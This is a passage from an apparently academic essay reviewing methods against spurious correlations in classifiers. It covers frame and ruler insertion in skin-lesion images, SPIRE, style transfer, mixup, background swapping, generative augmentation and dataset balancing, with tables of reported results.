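An inserted frame had made DenseNet and the Vision Transformer nearly useless. After the new training, frames hardly affected either network, and neither did worse on unmodified images. EfficientNet, which had relied on frames least, also improved least.

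Insertion helped with glasses too. Switched predictions fell from 908 to 236 for DenseNet, from 801 to 237 for EfficientNet and from 262 to 145 for the Vision Transformer. At those settings, F1 on unmodified faces stayed within about half a percentage point of its original value.

### The cost on unmodified images

Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues describe the increase in errors as negligible. Their own results support this for some combinations of network and artefact, but not for all. These are the F1 scores on unmodified skin images at each insertion probability:

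| Network and artefact | p = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121, frames | 88.2% | 87.8% | 88.2% | 88.5% | 87.5% |
| DenseNet121, rulers | 89.6% | 89.8% | 88.9% | 90.4% | 88.6% |
| EfficientNet-B2, frames | 86.6% | 83.2% | 79.1% | 78.1% | 73.0% |
| EfficientNet-B2, rulers | 87.9% | 87.9% | 89.0% | 85.5% | 88.6% |
| Vision Transformer, frames | 88.9% | unreliable | 90.2% | 88.3% | 90.3% |
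| Vision Transformer, rulers | 88.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% | 78.9% | 78.8% |

The networks in the p = 0 column trained without insertion, so each network's two scores should be about the same. DenseNet's differ by 1.4 points and EfficientNet's by 1.3. Differences of that size are probably due to chance variation between training runs.

EfficientNet's decline with frames is far larger than that, and it grows with every increase in p. At p = 1, the network scored almost the same on unmodified images (73.0%) and framed ones (72.9%), but both scores were below the 73.8% that the ordinary network scored on framed images. Even at p = 0.5, which the researchers recommend as the best general compromise, EfficientNet scored 79.1% on unmodified images and 73.2% on framed ones, both lower than the ordinary network's scores.

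The Vision Transformer lost between 8.6 and 10.1 points when trained with rulers. Inserting a ruler switched only 189 of the ordinary network's predictions, or 2.5%, so training with rulers had little to improve. At p = 0.75 the number of switched predictions rose to 290, contrary to the paper's conclusion that every probability above zero reduced it.

The researchers suggest that a network trained with the artefact in nearly every image overfits to modified images and does worse on clean ones. Too little training may also be the cause, because they kept the number of epochs and all other settings the same for every p, and a network may need longer to learn from more varied images. Neither explanation accounts for the Vision Transformer's results, since it lost nothing when every training image had a frame but lost nine points when a quarter of them had an extra ruler.

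One entry is missing from the table because of a printing error in the original paper. The Vision Transformer's row for frames at p = 0.25 exactly repeats EfficientNet's number of switched predictions and all its F1 scores. *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, contains the same duplicate. The row matters little, because the Vision Transformer's other three results with frames all support the same conclusion.

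A more serious limitation is that the insertion test uses pasted artefacts. Using separate templates for training and testing rules out simple memorisation of six frames. But a pasted frame may have a sharper edge or a more even black than a natural one, and a network could learn to ignore pasted frames while still treating natural ones as a sign of melanoma. It would then do very well on the test despite still having the shortcut. Comparing false alarms on benign lesions with natural frames before and after the new training could reveal this, but the paper reports no such comparison.

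Mikołajczyk-Bareła's doctoral thesis, *Data augmentation and explainability for bias discovery and mitigation in deep learning* (2023), includes the method and describes its aim as reducing the influence of bias rather than eliminating it. The frame counts show why random insertion alone can't be expected to eliminate it.

### How much random insertion weakens the correlation

Suppose that pasted frames look exactly like natural ones, and that an image which already has a frame keeps it. Let m be the share of malignant images with a frame and b the share of benign ones. Inserting frames into a share q of all images, regardless of label, changes the class ratio from m/b to

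[m + (1 − m)q] / [b + (1 − b)q]

In the hand-annotated ISIC sample, the share of images with a frame is m = 0.2605 for malignant images and b = 0.052 for benign ones. Inserting a frame into each image with probability q = 0.5 raises these shares to 0.630 and 0.526, so the ratio between them falls from 5.01 to about 1.20.

An image without a frame also carries evidence, and insertion does not weaken it. Before insertion, 73.95% of malignant images and 94.8% of benign ones have no frame, a ratio of 0.78. Inserting frames into half of the images halves both percentages and leaves their ratio at 0.78. The same cancellation happens for any q below 1:

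| Share of images receiving a frame | Class ratio, frame | Class ratio, no frame | Chance of malignancy with a frame | Chance without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.01 | 0.78 | 83% | 44% |
| 0.25 | 1.54 | 0.78 | 61% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.78 | 54.5% | 44% |
| 0.75 | 1.07 | 0.78 | 52% | 44% |
| 1 | 1.00 | none left | 50% | none left |

Inserting the frame into half of the images provides most of the benefit. A model that could see only the frame would reduce its average logarithmic loss from 0.693 to 0.649 on the original sample, but only to 0.688 after this insertion. The advantage of using the frame falls by about seven-eighths, so ordinary training pushes the model much less strongly towards the shortcut.

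The effect on individual predictions is smaller than one would expect from the fall from 5.01 to 1.20. Pasting a frame into a test image replaces the evidence of a missing frame with that of a frame, so it multiplies the odds of malignancy by the ratio for a frame divided by the ratio for no frame. This factor is 5.01 / 0.78 = 6.4 before random insertion and 1.20 / 0.78 = 1.5 after it.

This comparison assumes that a model combines this evidence perfectly with the lesion's appearance, and that frames are unrelated to that appearance within each class. Before insertion, a frame would switch the prediction for every lesion with an estimated chance of malignancy between 13% and 50%. Afterwards, it would switch only those between 39% and 50%. Few predictions would then change for a network that is confident about most lesions, which fits the small counts for DenseNet and the Vision Transformer.

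As long as some images remain without frames, the odds would still change by a factor of at least 1 / 0.78, or 1.28, however high q is. Putting a frame on every image removes the correlation completely, and Anders and colleagues mention this as an option. But the model is then never trained on unframed lesions, although most of the lesions it is used on may have no frame.

The alternative is to insert frames only where they are missing. Adding frames to 417 of the 1,897 frameless benign images (about 22%) brings the number of framed benign images to 521, the same as the number of framed malignant ones. Both class ratios become 1, so frames no longer predict the diagnosis. This method keeps every image, whereas balancing the sample by dropping images would discard 835.

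This solution depends much more on pasted frames looking like natural ones. All 417 pasted frames surround benign lesions. If the network can tell them from natural frames, a pasted frame becomes a reliable sign of a benign lesion, while the natural frames keep their original class ratio of 5.01. Blind insertion avoids creating this cue because it adds frames to the same share of both classes. Insertion alone can't both equalise the total number of frames and spread the pasted ones evenly, because the classes start with different numbers of natural frames.

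### Adding and removing to reach a chosen balance

One solution is to combine insertion with removal. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) does this with a method called SPIRE. Its main example comes from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with every object outlined. A network trained to detect tennis rackets found 86.6% of those in pictures with people, but only 41.2% of those in pictures without people. Hiding the people in pictures that contained both people and rackets changed the network's answer 63% of the time.

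SPIRE sorts the training images into four groups: those with both a racket and a person, only a racket, only a person, or neither. It then makes edited copies, adding or removing rackets and people, until a person is equally likely with and without a racket. It also aims to keep traces of editing, such as the grey boxes that cover removed objects, from predicting the label.

Plumb and colleagues work through a set of 200 images in which 90% of the pictures with a person also contain a racket, and compare SPIRE with an earlier method that removes one of the two objects at random:

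| Group | Original | After random removal | After SPIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 55 | 90 |
| Person only | 10 | 55 | 90 |
| Neither | 90 | 110 | 90 |

After random removal, 62% of the images with a person contain a racket, compared with 33% of those without, so the correlation is weaker but still substantial. With SPIRE, both figures are 50%. SPIRE makes 160 edited copies, half by adding an object and half by removing one. In each half, 40 images contain a racket and 40 do not, so the presence of an edit does not help predict the answer.

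This works because adding or removing a racket changes the correct label, but adding a frame to a photograph of a benign mole doesn't make the mole malignant. When edits can't change the label, SPIRE makes one copy of each image, with the cue removed if it was there and added if it was not. For the ISIC sample, each class would then have as many images with a frame as without one. But of the 625 images with an erased frame, 521 (83%) would be malignant, the same proportion as among the images that originally had a frame. If erasing leaves visible traces, the network can use them as it used the frames. Plumb and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

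The method still worked on photographs of runways and streets, where a network had learned to recognise runways by the aeroplanes on them. On a test set weighted so that aeroplanes did not help, *average precision*, which rises towards 100% as a model ranks true cases above false ones, went from 48.9% to 83.2%. On the original mix of images, where aeroplanes did help, it fell from 95.0% to 92.8%. These scores are stronger evidence than the results of an insertion test because they come from unedited photographs, so a network could not have gained by recognising signs of editing.

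The gains were much smaller when Plumb and colleagues corrected 29 misleading pairs of objects across all of COCO. Average precision rose from 46.2% to 47.3% on the balanced test but fell from 64.1% to 63.7% on the original mix. Without further training, the corrected network also scored 41.3%, up from 38.9%, on UnRel, a collection of pictures of objects in unusual settings.

They also tried SPIRE on ISIC images with coloured patches, using a simple program to locate the patches. Average precision rose from 71.0% to 76.4% on the balanced test. Too few malignant lesions had patches to test on natural images, so the researchers had to use edited ones. This result therefore has the same limitation as the test with pasted frames.

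Balancing a cue does not guarantee that a model will ignore it. In COCO, people appear in 54% of all pictures and in 54% of pictures with toothbrushes, so the presence of a person does not help predict a toothbrush. Yet removing the people changed the network's prediction about toothbrushes at least 40% of the time. Conversely, in controlled training sets with very strong correlations, 5 of 13 pairs of objects caused little or no loss of accuracy. Plumb and colleagues conclude that a correlation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to learn a misleading pattern. The class ratio therefore helps in deciding how many frames to insert, but only testing the trained model can show whether the insertion worked.

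### Letting a generator make the insertions

Templates suit frames and rulers, which look much the same wherever they appear. For cues that have to fit the anatomy around them, researchers have begun to use generative models. *RoentMod* (2025) presents a tool that edits signs of disease into chest X-rays. Adding one disease changed existing classifiers' predictions for others, which suggests that the classifiers were using diseases as cues for one another. Training on real X-rays together with their edited versions reduced this effect. It also improved accuracy for every disease tested, including on real X-rays from two datasets not used in training, so the improvement can't be explained by the network learning to recognise edits.

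Comparisons with methods that change the training objective are less one-sided. *Reveal to Revise* (2023) tested Class Artifact Compensation on ISIC images with coloured patches and with an artificial artefact. The most consistent results came from another method, which adds a penalty to the loss when the network relies on pixels inside an artefact's mask.

In Delzer and Bender's 2026 comparison, the most consistently effective method was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which makes small edits to images to flip the network's decision, then adds the edited images to the training set. It was the only method they tested that did not need labels showing which images contained the misleading cue. They did not test random insertion, so their results don't show whether the more elaborate edits are worth the extra computation for an artefact as easy to imitate as a black frame.

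## The case for broad augmentation that names no particular cue

Removal and random insertion both require someone to have noticed the artefact, and some artefacts, such as a slight blur from one clinic's lens, are easy to miss. Supporters of broad augmentation therefore list properties that should never affect the answer, such as the object's position, the image's brightness and the background, and vary them all at random during training. If a hidden cue depends on one of these properties, the variation weakens it without anyone having to find it.

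### Making a misleading feature harder to learn

Developers routinely train image classifiers on cropped, shifted and flipped copies of their data. Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022), in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, offer an explanation of why such small changes help so much. In their example of a cow detector, most photographs of cows contain grass, so a network may learn to detect grass and then memorise the few cows standing in deserts. Blurring black-and-white copies of the photographs removes the fine texture of the grass but leaves the cow. Grass still predicts the label just as well, but it is now harder to detect, so the network learns the cow instead.

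If nearly all the cows in the training images face right, the network may learn to recognise only right-facing cows and memorise the few that face left. Adding a flipped copy of each image makes both directions equally common.

Shen and colleagues proved a version of the flipping argument for a two-layer network. In their model, one patch of each image shows a genuine feature of the class, such as a right-facing cow, and another holds strong random noise that is different in every image. The network can memorise an image by its noise. It learns a genuine feature before it memorises the images containing that feature only if

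ρ ≫ σ^q / n

Here ρ is the share of images with the feature, σ is the strength of the noise, n is the number of images, and q (at least 3) describes how weakly the network responds to faint signals. Suppose n is 1,000 and σ^q is 50. Ignoring constants, the threshold is then 5%. If 2% of the cows face left, the network memorises them. Adding a flipped copy of every image raises their share to 50% and lowers the threshold to 2.5%, so the network learns both directions.

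The network in the proof fits every training image without augmentation but does little better than guessing on new images with rare features, while augmentation brings its error on new images close to zero. The result assumes far more input dimensions than images, and it concerns noise unique to each image rather than a cue shared by many images.

For shared cues, Shen and colleagues only outline a proof. The speed at which the network learns such a cue depends on the difference between the cue's frequencies in the two classes and on its strength in the image. Pasting frames onto half of all images, for instance, would halve the difference in frequency, and blurring reduces the cue's strength.

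They tested the idea on cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, whose photographs are 32 pixels square. They added a row of random pixel values to some of the training images, in the upper half for cats and the lower half for dogs, and tested the network on photographs without the row. In one version of the training set, the row stayed in place. In another, they moved it up or down at random by up to two pixels in every epoch and changed nothing else.

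When the line was in row 15 for cats and row 16 for dogs, moving it mixed up the positions, since a dog's line could also land in four of the five rows open to a cat's. Accuracy then stayed about the same for almost any share of marked images. Moving the line could also improve accuracy when it started in rows 9 and 22, which are too far apart for the positions to overlap. A line in the upper half still always meant a cat and one in the lower half a dog, but the network relied on the cue less because it had become harder to learn. Augmentation can therefore weaken a shortcut even when it doesn't balance the dataset.

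Cropping the whole image at random sometimes worked better still, probably because it moved the animals' own features too. In another experiment, on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, a network trained on 25,000 photographs and one altered copy of each did almost as well as one trained on 50,000 different photographs. Shen and colleagues take this as further support for their explanation, because one copy is too few to teach a network that position never matters.

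### Repainting photographs in random styles

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known attempt to randomise a whole type of feature. Its test pictures had conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network.

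The researchers then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. This *style transfer* keeps the large shapes but replaces the surface detail, so a patch of fur or feathers no longer indicates the class. They tested this with networks that process an image only in small pieces. With pieces 9 pixels wide, such a network had the right class among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ordinary photographs. When the network was trained and tested on repainted photographs, the figure was only 10.0%.

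ResNet-50 trained on the repainted set, called Stylized-ImageNet, classified images by shape 81% of the time. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.13% to 60.18%. Training on both sets and then briefly on ordinary photographs alone raised accuracy to 76.72%, slightly above the original. The network trained only on repainted images was also more robust to nearly every distortion tested, except blurring.

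*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the view, widely accepted for several years, that convolutional networks prefer texture. It points out that the "texture" in the conflicting pictures also contained colour and pieces of outline, and covered the background as well as the object. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

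Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one type of feature at a time and measured how much of its accuracy each network kept:

| | Texture smoothed | Large shapes broken up | Small shapes broken up | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |

By this measure, the older network depended mainly on small shapes, such as an ear or a wheel, and modern training, which includes stronger augmentation, greatly reduced that dependence. The smoothing filter removed only about half of the texture by the researchers' metrics, so the 80% probably understates how much texture matters. Still, a network that loses so little when texture is weakened can hardly be classifying by texture alone.

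The dispute does not change the measured benefits of repainting, but it weakens the original explanation for them. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier evidence that repainting may make networks more robust whether or not it makes them prefer shape. Broad augmentation can evidently work for reasons its designers did not have in mind, which makes it hard to predict where else it will work.

### Mixing pairs of examples

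*Mixup* blends two training examples and their labels in the same proportion:

x_mix = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ,  y_mix = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

The blending proportion λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Blending discourages a network from memorising single images, but it does not necessarily break a spurious correlation. Waterbirds, a standard test set for shortcuts, consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. Blending 70% of a waterbird on water with 30% of a landbird on land gives a background that is 70% water and a label that is 70% waterbird, so the background still predicts the label.

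Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, fix this by choosing the pairs. Their method, LISA, sometimes blends two examples that have the same label but different cues, such as a waterbird on water and a waterbird on land. The background varies while the label stays the same. At other times it blends examples that share a cue and differ in label, so the label varies while the background stays the same. The table gives worst-group accuracy on four datasets:

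| Dataset | Label and misleading cue | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group distributionally robust optimisation | LISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | Digit and colour | 0.0% | 66.0% | 68.6% | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds | Bird and background | 63.7% | 88.0% | 90.6% | 89.2% |
| CelebA | Sex and hair colour | 47.8% | 83.3% | 87.2% | 89.3% |
| CivilComments | Toxicity and group mentioned | 56.0% | 69.2% | 70.0% | 72.6% |

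Reweighting alone gives most of the improvement over ordinary training, and LISA adds between 1 and 7 points to that. LISA also lacks the main attraction of broad augmentation, because someone has to label the cue in every example. The dataset must also already contain some waterbirds on land, or there is nothing to blend.

### Replacing the background

Swapping backgrounds needs no such exceptions. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, had people mark the bird on a coarse grid in 287 images, about 5% of the Waterbirds training set. A small network trained on these marks located the bird in the remaining images. An inpainting network then filled the holes where the birds had been, and during training the program pasted each bird onto randomly chosen backgrounds.

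The quality of the filling hardly mattered. Using the average colour of the image instead of an inpainting network lowered worst-group accuracy by about two points. Masks that left part of the bird in the background lowered it much more.

Roder and Schweighofer trained on the full dataset, which has 240 birds on the "wrong" background among 4,795, and again after dropping those 240:

| Training | Worst-group accuracy, exceptions kept | Worst-group accuracy, exceptions dropped |
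|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Ordinary, with mixup, CutMix and colour changes | 74.3% | 15.9% |
| Group distributionally robust optimisation | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Background swapping | about 93% | 92.2% |

Background swapping barely suffered from the loss of the exceptions, because it makes its own.

*ForAug* (Nauen, Moser and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to all of ImageNet and also varied the size and position of each object. Accuracy on test sets that differ from ImageNet rose by up to 19 points. On ImageNet itself, a mid-sized Vision Transformer improved from 69.5% to 75.5% when the other augmentation was basic, but a network of the same size stayed at 81.9% when the other augmentation was strong.

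Other developers generate new scenery. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) used a diffusion model to paint four new backgrounds around each object, from prompts such as "lake" or "forest". They first trained the network to represent the same bird similarly on different backgrounds, then trained it to classify the bird. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds reached 92.5%, compared with 70.8% for ordinary training.

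Without that first stage it was 89.6%. Group distributionally robust optimisation reached 91.6% in the same comparison without any generated images, so the images alone seem to have added nothing on this dataset. The full method led much more clearly on MetaShift, a set of everyday photographs with misleading contexts, with 81.7% against 67.1%.

All these methods still require somebody to know which part of the image is irrelevant. Targeting the background is much broader than targeting a ruler and covers artefacts that nobody has noticed, but it misses artefacts that lie on the object or affect the whole image.

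### Variations that miss the cue or damage the label

The result for mixup, CutMix and colour changes in the Waterbirds table most weakens the case for broad augmentation. (CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels by area.) Once the exceptions were gone, this heavy augmentation cut worst-group accuracy by more than half. It also did harm on a set of vehicles and on a set of dog photographs, where worst-group accuracy in the easiest test fell from 89.1% to 31.6%.

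Roder and Schweighofer had expected an improvement. The network did about as well as the ordinary one on Waterbirds validation images, which rules out too little training as the cause, and they suspect that the augmentation strengthened the preference for backgrounds. Under the theory of Shen and colleagues, this could happen if blending and recolouring removed the fine detail that distinguishes bird species but left lakes recognisable. The genuine features would then be harder to learn, while the misleading background would remain easy.

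Random variation thus weakens a shortcut only if it affects the cue more than the object. Moving the line in the cat and dog pictures helped because the line's position differed between the two classes. Cropping does little to weaken a background shortcut because two crops of the same photograph usually share a background, as Yadav and colleagues note.

Varying a feature can also destroy evidence for the correct label. A bus remains recognisable when its photograph is stylised, but dermatologists use colour to judge moles. When Burgert and colleagues tested networks trained on medical images, removing colour substantially reduced accuracy on most of the colour datasets. Stylising dermoscopic photographs would make colour useless as a cue, leaving some melanomas indistinguishable from harmless moles. Choosing what to vary therefore takes nearly as much knowledge of the task as choosing which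 artefact to erase.

### Generators trained on biased images

A generator can learn what real lesions look like and produce as many as needed, but it learns from the same biased collection, so generated images may not avoid this problem. A diffusion model that produces images from labels learns how the two occur together, and *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026) warns that any spurious correlation in the training data will therefore bias its output.

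Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Carrasco Limeros (2022), in *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images*, measured this on ISIC. A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) consists of a generator that makes images and a second network that tries to tell them from real ones. The researchers trained one conditional GAN, which produces either class on request, and a separate unconditional GAN for each class. They then annotated 1,000 images per class from each source by hand:

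| Source | Frames, benign | Frames, malignant | Rulers, benign | Rulers, malignant | No artefact, benign | No artefact, malignant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 57 | 251 | 211 | 287 | 269 | 141 |
| Conditional GAN | 84 | 365 | 186 | 110 | 352 | 328 |
| Unconditional GANs | 78 | 381 | 94 | 41 | 412 | 289 |

The class ratio for frames hardly changed, from 4.4 in the real photographs to 4.3 and 4.9 in the generated ones. But every frame on a generated benign lesion was faint or only a few pixels wide, while the generated malignant lesions had large black rings or heavy shadows. A classifier could therefore treat a large black frame as certain proof of malignancy in the generated images, but not in the real ones.

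The GANs reversed the weak correlation between rulers and malignancy and made it stronger. Rulers were somewhat more common beside malignant lesions in the real photographs, but about twice as common beside benign lesions in the generated ones. Rare artefacts such as dust and printed dates disappeared, which is why so many generated images were clean.

The researchers next trained classifiers on different mixtures, adding 15,000 generated malignant images to the real ones, and ran the counterfactual insertion test with five different frames on 7,530 real test images:

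| Training images | Predictions switched by a frame (average) | F1, unmodified images | F1, frames inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 129 | 92.0% | 89.0% |
| Real and conditional GAN | 223 | 89.7% | 84.9% |
| Real and unconditional GANs | 59 | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| Conditional GAN only | 290 | 80.4% | 79.3% |
| Unconditional GANs only | 413 | 76.0% | 75.0% |

Images from the conditional GAN made the classifier more sensitive to frames, which is consistent with the objection. Images from the unconditional GANs made it less sensitive, even though 38% of their malignant lesions had frames, compared with 25% of the real ones. Mikołajczyk and colleagues suggest that a generator trained on one class captures that class more consistently. The result for real images also varied greatly between frames, and the medians (77 and 51) are closer than the averages. I would not rely on the improvement unless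 it were replicated, but the frame counts in the generated images are clearly biased.

More recent generators can do better. *When Generative Augmentation Hurts* (2026) compares generators on pet breeds. Images from a GAN worsened the bias because the GAN had very few examples to learn from and lost variety, while images from a diffusion model adapted to the same data nearly corrected it. In *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026), researchers deliberately linked patients' sex to fluid around the lungs in a set of chest X-rays. Adding generated X-rays improved a classifier's performance on test images without that link, but the researchers knew the cue and could tell the generator to vary it. *SAGE* (2026) is meant for cases where the cue is unknown. It sorts the training images into clusters of similar pictures and generates new ones for each cluster, which can help only if the clusters happen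 to divide the images by the cue.

### Searching for the variation automatically

If people cannot know which variation will alter a hidden cue, a program might find it. Adversarial methods modify an image in whatever way most increases the classifier's error, on the assumption that this will change the features the classifier relies on.

*Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (Duboudin, Dellandréa and colleagues, 2023) presents such a method for datasets in which the correlation has no exceptions. A first classifier trains normally and picks up the shortcut. An encoder and a decoder then learn to separate what that classifier uses in each image from the rest. The decoder produces a new version of the image that keeps the rest intact but makes a final classifier's predictions as evenly spread across the classes as possible. The final classifier trains on both the originals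 and the altered versions, so it has to use other features to classify the altered ones.

When each handwritten digit had its own colour in training, the method raised accuracy on test digits of a single colour from 18.8% to 97.3%. In another experiment, CIFAR-10 training photographs contained a small red square in a different place for each class. The method raised accuracy from 10.0%, which is chance, to 75.6% on test photographs where the square's position didn't help to identify the class. The same network reached 77.4% when trained on photographs without the square, so the method recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to the shortcut.

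In these tests, the cue was uninformative but not misleading. When the square was in its usual place, the final classifier scored 98.0%, far above the 77.4% that the photographs alone allowed. It had learned to recognise the objects but still used the square, so a square in the wrong place might well cause errors. Duboudin and colleagues kept the shortcut on purpose, because their method cannot distinguish spurious features from genuine ones. In a collection of mole images, for example, the feature that the first classifier uses most might be pigment, which is a genuine feature.

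The gain was also much smaller on realistic photographs. BAR is a set of pictures of six activities. Its training pictures mostly show each activity in a typical setting, such as climbers against grey rock, while its test pictures show unusual settings. Test accuracy rose from 49.1% to 54.4%, about the same as the 54.3% achieved by an earlier method that gives more weight to the exceptions in the training data.

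## The case that no dataset can be freed of every bias

Every remedy so far handles some cues and misses others. Some researchers argue that developers can never free a dataset of every misleading cue, whatever the method. They have four different reasons, which writers often run together:

1. A dataset contains too many cues for anyone to list.
2. Some cues cannot be separated from the object that the model has to recognise.
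3. Balancing each cue separately leaves combinations of cues that still predict the label.
4. Whether a cue is spurious depends on what the model is for, so no dataset is clean for every purpose.

The argument from combinations is supported by a proof. The argument from numbers is mostly a judgement about how much effort is needed, and better tools could change it. Inseparable cues certainly exist, but how common they are is an empirical question. The point about purpose concerns the meaning of "spurious", so it holds regardless of how much effort developers make.

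Most of the debate has been about text, because that is where researchers have tried hardest to balance whole datasets.

### Balancing by adding and by filtering

One way to balance a dataset is to add examples. In VQA, a collection of questions about photographs, models could guess many answers from the wording of the question alone. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) describes how the developers of VQA's second version paired each question with another photograph for which the answer was different, so that the wording alone no longer determined the answer.

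The alternative is *adversarial filtering*, which drops the examples that a model finds easy. *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023) describes a widely used version called AFLite:

1. Convert every example into a list of numbers with a language model.
2. Train a simple linear classifier on a random subset and use it to predict the labels of the other examples.
3. Repeat this 20 times with different subsets.
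4. Give each example a score, the number of correct predictions divided by the number of predictions.
5. Delete the examples that score above 0.8.

If an example was outside the training subset in 10 of the 20 rounds and the classifier got it right in 9 of them, the example scores 0.9 and is removed. The reasoning is that a linear classifier is too simple to do the real task, so an example it keeps getting right probably contains an artefact.

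AFLite first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), a set of sentences in which the reader has to work out which of two things a missing word refers to. The dataset's developers used 6,000 of their 53,000 examples to adapt the language model that represented each example as numbers, discarded those 6,000, and filtered the other 47,000. Earlier adversarial filtering had required training a new model in every round, which took a great deal of computation with large models.

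*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) reports that the AFLite filter deletes even examples with biases that nobody had identified, which partly answers the argument that there are too many cues to list. But the filter scores examples only by how easy they are, so it will also delete examples that are easy for good reasons.

### One standard for every word

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a strict standard for a balanced text dataset. Each word, taken alone, should leave every label equally likely:

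P(Y = y | word i appears) = 1 / (number of labels)

With two labels, the probability of each label must be one half for every word. This is the condition that a frame should not change the probability of malignancy, applied to the whole vocabulary at once.

By this standard, the link between "amazing" and a positive film review is spurious, even though reviewers mostly use the word as praise. "Amazing" can follow a "not" or be sarcastic, so a competent reader does not judge a review by that word alone. Gardner and colleagues accept that the link is useful to anyone who only wants to classify reviews accurately, but their standard is meant for testing whether a machine understands language.

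They also worked out why real datasets fail it. Suppose that the people collecting reviews draw from a perfectly balanced source, but reject a share r of the negative reviews that contain "amazing". Among the reviews they keep,

P(positive | "amazing" appears) = 1 / (2 − r)

If they reject one in ten, the probability is 52.6% instead of 50%. In a dataset with 100 uses of the word, chance could easily produce a difference this large. With 10,000 uses, the difference is 5.3 standard errors, enough to pass a strict statistical test that covers 28,000 words at once. Collecting more data in the same way therefore makes the artefact easier to detect but no smaller. Employing more annotators helps if their habits differ, but it doesn't remove the habits they share.

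Gardner and colleagues ran this test on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A very large number of the dataset's about 28,000 distinct words failed, including ordinary ones such as "for" and "to". The researchers then gave a trained model single words as input. On average, the 50 words most strongly linked to a label raised the model's probability for that label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the 50 most weakly linked words did. Single words are an unnatural input, as the researchers acknowledge, so the effect may differ in full sentences.

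### Too many cues to list

A program can go through the vocabulary of a text dataset word by word, but photographs have no equivalent list. Anders and colleagues call it hopeless to inspect today's largest image datasets by hand and remove the artefacts, and Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues describe removing all potential biases as "often difficult, if not impossible".

Leaving a single cue unbalanced can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or larger than 5. They replaced the top of each image with red or blue noise, and the colour usually matched the answer. Worst-group accuracy was 38.0% with ordinary training and 83.6% after they balanced the colours. When they added a green cross whose position was also correlated with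 the answer, and again balanced only the colours, worst-group accuracy was 55.5%.

The experiment shows the harm of overlooking a cue, but not that the cue was impossible to find. The researchers point to methods that handle several known cues together. Anders and colleagues responded to the size of modern datasets by automating part of the search for such cues.

Calude and Longo (2016), in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, come closest to a proof that cues are unavoidable. They use Ramsey theory, the mathematics of patterns that must appear in any large enough collection. For example, any group of six people includes either three who all know one another or three who are all strangers to one another. Similarly, any database above a certain size must contain any given type of correlation, even if its entries are random. Calude and Longo conclude that most correlations in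 very large databases are spurious.

The theorem guarantees only that a pattern exists somewhere in the data. The pattern need not be related to the label, appear in many examples or be easy for a network to learn, whereas a black frame around a mole meets all three conditions. The theorem is a good reason not to trust every correlation a search finds, but it gives little indication of which shortcuts a trained model will use.

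### Balanced words, unbalanced pairs

Schwartz and Stanovsky accept the reasoning behind the single-word standard and extend it. If "amazing" is suspect because context can reverse it, so is "very good", because "not" can come before it. Their example is a training set of four phrases:

| | Text | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Training | very good | positive |
| Training | very bad | negative |
| Training | not good | negative |
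| Training | not bad | positive |
| Test | not very good | negative |
| Test | good | positive |

Each of the four words appears once in a positive phrase and once in a negative one, so the training set meets the single-word standard. A model can reach perfect training accuracy either by learning that "not" reverses the word after it or by memorising the four pairs. A model that memorised the pairs will label "not very good" positive, because it contains "very good". It can only guess the label of "good", which contains none of the pairs.

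To rule out this shortcut, the developers would have to balance pairs of words as well. Schwartz and Stanovsky show what that does with the function XOR ("exclusive or"), whose output is 1 if two symbols differ and 0 if they match. The left half of the table is the original training set, and the right half contains the examples needed to balance the pairs:

| Original input | Label | Added input | Label |
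|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | * 0 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 | * 0 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 | * 1 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 0 | * 1 1 | 1 |

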